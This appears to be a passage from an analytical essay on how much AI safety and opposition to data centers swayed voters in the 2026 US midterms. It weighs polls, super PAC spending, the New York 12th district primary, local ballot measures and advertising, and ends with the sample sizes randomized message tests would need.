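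The smaller results could also easily be too high. If only 10% on each side would otherwise have voted the other way, the gain at 3% salience falls from 0.78 points to 0.16. If the people who vote on the issue are evenly divided, the gain disappears. On the other hand, the formula leaves out any supporters who turn out because of the issue.

The estimate for AI safety alone is even lower. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harms from AI. If the same 15% share of the 3% who put data centers first voted on AI harms, they would make up about 0.45% of the electorate, and the margin would move by 0.12 points under the original assumptions. Even this estimate is high for AI safety, because "AI harms" can include lost jobs and harm to children.

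Shifts of this size matter only in very close races, such as the 2024 election in California's 13th congressional district, which Adam Gray won by 187 votes out of about 211,000. A shift of 0.26 points there would have moved almost 550 votes. But dozens of minor issues could each have moved as many, so a campaign would still have to show that AI was a better use of its time than the others.

### The argument over salience

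Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, told a panel a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, Mills reports. Lundry reaches a similar conclusion from more data. He calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centers were the part that voters could see and vote against. When TrueDot.ai asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 38% picked the economy, 27% grocery costs, and 10% data centers.

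In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% thought AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% thought inflation and the cost of living would be. The survey did not measure voters' own views, but it helps explain why few members of Congress would have seen an electoral reason to make AI a priority.

Reason, by contrast, argues that 3% is large for an issue that hardly existed in 2024. It also points out that voters' main fear about data centers is higher electricity prices, so anger at data centers adds to the broader anger about the cost of living. Lundry agrees about the electricity bills but draws the opposite lesson. They disagree partly about labels, since the same angry voter can count as evidence for a data center election or an affordability election. Lundry's reading is more useful for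 a candidate who wants to campaign on AI safety, because a voter who wants lower electricity bills has no particular reason to favor safety tests for AI models.

Jobs may be a stronger link between AI and the economy. Pew found that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 44% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Michigan and Texas, said younger union members in Michigan worried about what AI would do to the careers they were starting. Voters he heard from were upset less about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. If layoffs that people blame on AI become common, many who now answer "the economy" could start to answer "AI".

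Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told the same panel that AI was only beginning to drive elections. The polls support this better for data centers than for AI in general. Gallup's computers and technology category was still only about 1% in September. Reason cited no 2024 poll to compare with the 3%, but assumed, plausibly, that nobody would have named data centers then.

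Others argue that the issue had already decided races. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published as AI boosters. This is weak evidence that supporting AI hurt them without the share of boosters among Republicans who won. Republicans were also losing seats for many other reasons in a year when only 34% of adults approved of President Trump in Pew's July survey.

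The exit polls offer more direct but still ambiguous evidence. CBS News reports that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. In Ohio, where data centers were a campaign issue, CBS News (2026) found that these opponents voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race. But this pattern would appear even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. According to Lundry's account of the CBS figures, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If an electorate had equal numbers of each and everyone voted for their own party, 58% of the opponents would vote Democratic.

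The Republican figure is more informative because most Republicans opposed a local data center, yet CBS News found that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Some may have switched in places where the candidates clearly disagreed on the issue, and a few hundred such voters could decide a close race. An exit poll cannot detect them because a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after the candidates took up the issue.

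## How campaigns used the polls, and what happened in the 2026 elections

Polls on AI reached the 2026 campaigns largely through groups that wanted candidates to act on them. Early in the year, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and eight states with competitive Senate races. Its release, *New Polling*, reports that 81% of the 2,830 respondents in the House districts preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% preferred no regulation. Among the 3,969 respondents in the Senate states, the split was 81% to 6%. In the same release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, AIPI's sister lobby group, said the results showed a need for AI legislation now.

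The results are less useful to a candidate than to a lobbyist. The alternative offered to respondents was no regulation at all, as in the most one-sided question of AIPI's June survey, where 78% of voters nationally chose standards. Battleground voters answered much like everyone else, so the poll doesn't show where the issue would win the most votes. Its results for any single district are also imprecise, because the ten districts averaged 283 respondents each, which makes the margin of error about ±7.6 points.

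The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the technology industry, wrote a campaign guide called *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*. The guide cites polls on job losses, data centers and the pace of AI, and tells candidates that AI is "a top-of-mind issue for American voters." Those polls measure concern and support, but the open-ended polls of 2026 found that very few people had AI at the top of their minds.

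The guide suggests messages on five subjects: the public's say over AI, jobs, companies' liability, children, and oversight of the most powerful systems. A candidate could use most of them without mentioning catastrophe, because AI safety in the narrow sense appears only under the last subject. There, the center recommends comparing safety tests for AI to the brakes and airbags that cars must have.

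### What the super PACs advertised

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future, which favors a single national framework, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First launched months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

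Both networks say they support regulation. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) quotes a Leading the Future spokesperson as saying that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong." One disagreement is over state laws, which Public First wants to keep in force until federal rules are strong enough to replace them. But someone who wants AI regulated could listen to both networks and hear no difference. None of AIPI's eight June questions on oversight was about state laws.

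The two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital ads largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). This is some of the best evidence against the idea that support for AI regulation easily wins votes, because Public First had every reason to advertise on AI if it expected the issue to affect votes as strongly as it affects poll answers.

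Another possible explanation is that a super PAC cares more about gaining a lawmaker's gratitude than about persuading the public, and any effective ad can earn that gratitude, whatever its subject. Leading the Future also had a reason to avoid mentioning AI, since doing so might have reminded viewers who was paying for the ad.

Ahead of the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races too. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and that most of the biggest network's fall spending went to safe seats. Backing candidates in safe seats makes a super PAC's record look better than it is. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for the AI groups, boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. But in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted only ten wins in the 18 competitive races.

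Other groups did try to make AI itself the issue. Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California about candidates' positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states.

### The New York primary

AI regulation was most prominent in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state assemblymember who had once worked for the data company Palantir and had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law applies only to the largest AI developers. As Janssen explains, they must publish a yearly framework for assessing risks and dealing with threats, and disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. The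 state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or make false statements. Bores and his cosponsor had wanted fines of $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, but settled for $1 million and $3 million.

In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. In November 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, Leading the Future announced that it would target Bores. Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, said the industry wanted to show members of Congress that trying to regulate AI would end their careers.

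Outside groups spent more than $39 million on the race, according to Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat*. Using Politico's tally, City & State (2026) reported that a super PAC in the Leading the Future network spent roughly $8 million against Bores. Super PACs linked to Anthropic, and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent around $18 million for him. Sledge's total from federal records is lower, at $21.3 million for both sides, probably because it covers only the two main networks.

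Bores lost on June 23 to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher had 39% and Bores 35% with 85% of the vote counted. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10%.

Bores's loss may be a less clear defeat for AI safety than it appears, because Lasher also had strong backing. Bores wrote a law with 84% support, and outside groups spent more than twice as much for him as against him. But Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support Lasher. Together with the $8 million spent against Bores, that equals the $18 million that AI and cryptocurrency donors spent for Bores. Nadler and Hochul also endorsed Lasher.

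Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act, endorsed Bores's main rival, Lasher, and the Assembly in which both men served had passed the bill easily. A voter who liked the law therefore had no obvious reason to reject Lasher. Judging by the 84% figure, most voters probably met the first condition for issue voting, which is agreement with the candidate. It is much less clear that they saw an important difference between the leading candidates.

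Many voters may also have chosen for other reasons. Nichols (2026), in *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, describes candidates who ran on the rule of law, public health and the Kennedy name, while Lasher's supporters wanted someone to continue Nadler's work. 35% is not a bad result for an assemblymember in a field of eight, and the AI fight brought Bores attention he might not have had otherwise. The final count alone doesn't show whether AI helped Bores, hurt him or made no difference.

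Sledge suggests the race may have made the AI industry less publicly visible. If so, Leading the Future defeated Bores but made its support a greater liability for other candidates.

### Other candidates with a record on AI

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's Senate Bill 1047 and later legislation on AI transparency, ran for the House in San Francisco. His race is a poor test of whether AI safety matters to voters, whatever the result. He had represented the city in the state Senate for almost a decade and was well known for his work on housing, so many voters had firm opinions about him that had nothing to do with AI.

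Democrat Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado's 8th district is hard to count as a win for AI safety. He had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, and he beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, whom Newsweek rated as an AI booster. But the bill was mainly about discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Evans had also won the seat by less than one percentage point in 2024, so even a small national swing would have been enough to unseat him.

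Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, came closer to campaigning on AI safety in the narrow sense. He wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and he called AI the most important issue of the election. But Curi reports that he explicitly tied AI to jobs and affordability, so his vote total doesn't measure how many people supported him because of his position on superintelligence.

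### The local ballot measures

Voters showed their views on data centers most clearly in 41 local ballot contests on November 3. Opponents of development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have supported construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

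Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. This fits the surveys. In August, 65% of adults opposed a data center in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by four survey researchers in Talking Points Memo.

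A ballot measure, however, makes it easier for voters to act on an opinion. They don't need to have the subject in mind beforehand, because it is on the ballot, and they don't have to give up a party or candidate they like. Someone who ranks data centers fourteenth among the issues can still vote against one. The 40 wins are therefore strong evidence of support, because real voters made binding or official decisions, but weak evidence of salience.

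The 41 places were also not a random sample. Contests tend to arise where a developer wants to build or where residents have already organized. The measures varied from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to an outright ban in Ohio, and one in Kansas concerned battery storage. These factors probably don't fully explain the 40-to-1 record, but they make it a poor guide to how the whole country would vote.

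### Data centers in the races for office

Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes all three states as data center hot spots. In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham after running ads that called her "Data Center Darline." According to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Graham was the AI super PACs' biggest bet of the general election. Most of the other Republicans they backed also lost.

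Andrews's campaign shows one way industry money can backfire. Newsweek reports that Graham benefited from $4.5 million in AI money, and that the campaign's ads accused her of caring more about the president's data center than about the cost of living. Democrats in North Carolina also attacked House candidate Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. Voters who know nothing about AI policy can still understand that a candidate has a wealthy backer, so the money may distinguish candidates whose positions do not visibly differ.

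These victories do not show whether campaigning against data centers helped, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere. By November 6 they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, which Aronoff calls the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Many Democrats who ran against data centers would have won without mentioning them. Measuring the message's effect would require comparing their results with those of similar Democrats who campaigned on something else.

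In some states, the Republican candidates had also changed their positions. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) reported in August that Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were hurrying to join the backlash against data centers. By September, both parties had spent millions on ads attacking data centers, according to *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had become more skeptical of data centers before he lost. The issue may have been powerful enough to frighten him, but his shift also narrowed the difference between the candidates.

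Climate Power, the advocacy group that published the Hart Research exit poll, argues that Democrats still won the debate over AI data centers. It says neither party had an advantage on the issue among battleground voters in August, but Democrats led by 21 points on Election Day. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that these voters also agreed, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people.

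The Democrats' advantage on the issue grew from zero to 21 points in under three months. Advertising may have taught voters where the parties stood, or people may have first decided to vote for Democrats and then given them credit on a subject in the news. Comparing this gain with the Democrats' gain on an issue that neither side advertised would help separate the two explanations. If the gains were nearly equal, most of the change came from a general shift toward Democrats.

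### Did the advertising work?

Democrats acted as though data centers were a good campaign issue. Climate Power, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, counted $311 million in spending on ads that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats accounted for $234 million of that and Republicans for $71 million. More than 700 candidates ran digital ads about data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*).

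Other totals are much lower. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026), published three days before the election, gave a figure little more than half as large. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) cites estimates of $60 million for Democratic ads in 136 races about AI and holding technology companies accountable. The counts probably use different criteria for which ads to include, and an ad that mentions a data center may be mostly about something else. For example, a billboard for Jake Johnson, a House candidate in Minnesota, read, "We need lower prices, not data centers."

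Tech Oversight treats the spending as proof that the message worked. It argues that campaigns poll and test messages before they buy expensive ads, so more than 130 of them would not have chosen this one without conclusive results. But they may not have reached that conclusion independently, since campaigns share consultants and copy one another. According to Reason, operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and candidates had begun to talk about them less.

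After the election, Reason reported that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. If the ads caused the difference, that would be a strong reason for caution about campaigning on AI. But Reason based the finding on an X post by Dave Vorland and did not explain how Vorland compared the candidates.

The comparison could be misleading even if the numbers are right, because candidates choose their messages. Attacking data centers appeals to many Republicans, so Democrats in conservative districts had a particular reason to do it. For example, Democrats might get 48% in hard districts and 55% in easy ones without the ads, and the ads might add one point everywhere. If 80% of the candidates who run the ads are in hard districts, their average is 50.4%. If 80% of those who don't are in easy districts, their average is 53.6%. The candidates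 who run the ads would then average 3.2 points less than the others, even though the ads helped them.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if the strongest candidates were the quickest to take up a popular issue. It would be fairer to compare each Democrat's result with the party's earlier results in the same district, but that would still miss differences such as the quality of the opponent.

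### What a randomized test could settle

A randomized message test avoids the problem of candidates choosing their own messages by showing randomly assigned groups of respondents different ads for the same candidate. One group might see a warning about AI-assisted bioweapons, while others see ads about jobs, chatbots and children, or electricity bills. A control group sees an ad unrelated to politics. Everyone then answers the same question about how they will vote. Because the groups are assigned at random, any difference between their answers beyond sampling error comes from the ads.

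Candidates who care about AI safety most need to know how well the issue wins votes compared with other concerns about AI, and the advertising of 2026 is only a rough guide. Tech Oversight found that ads most often connected technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Candidates also warned about AI's dangers and promised to protect children, but less often. This suggests campaigns expected to win more votes by talking about electricity bills than about catastrophic risk, though it does not show how many more, or whether they were right.

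Message tests need large samples to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *δ* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 3.92/*δ*² people in each group when the vote is nearly even. That is about 1,570 people per group for a difference of five percentage points and 9,800 for two points. A test of four messages and a control group would therefore need 49,000 people to detect two-point differences.

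The effects that matter for AI safety may be even smaller. In the earlier example where 1% of voters choose a candidate based on AI, the candidate's vote share rises by 0.13 points. Detecting that change would take more than two million people in each group. A test of ordinary size could therefore show that warnings about AI persuade far fewer people than ads about electricity bills, but it could not rule out an effect large enough to decide a very close race.

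Even a large test would probably overstate an ad's effect in a campaign. Respondents watch the whole ad and answer minutes later, while voters may ignore it, forget it or see the opponent's reply.
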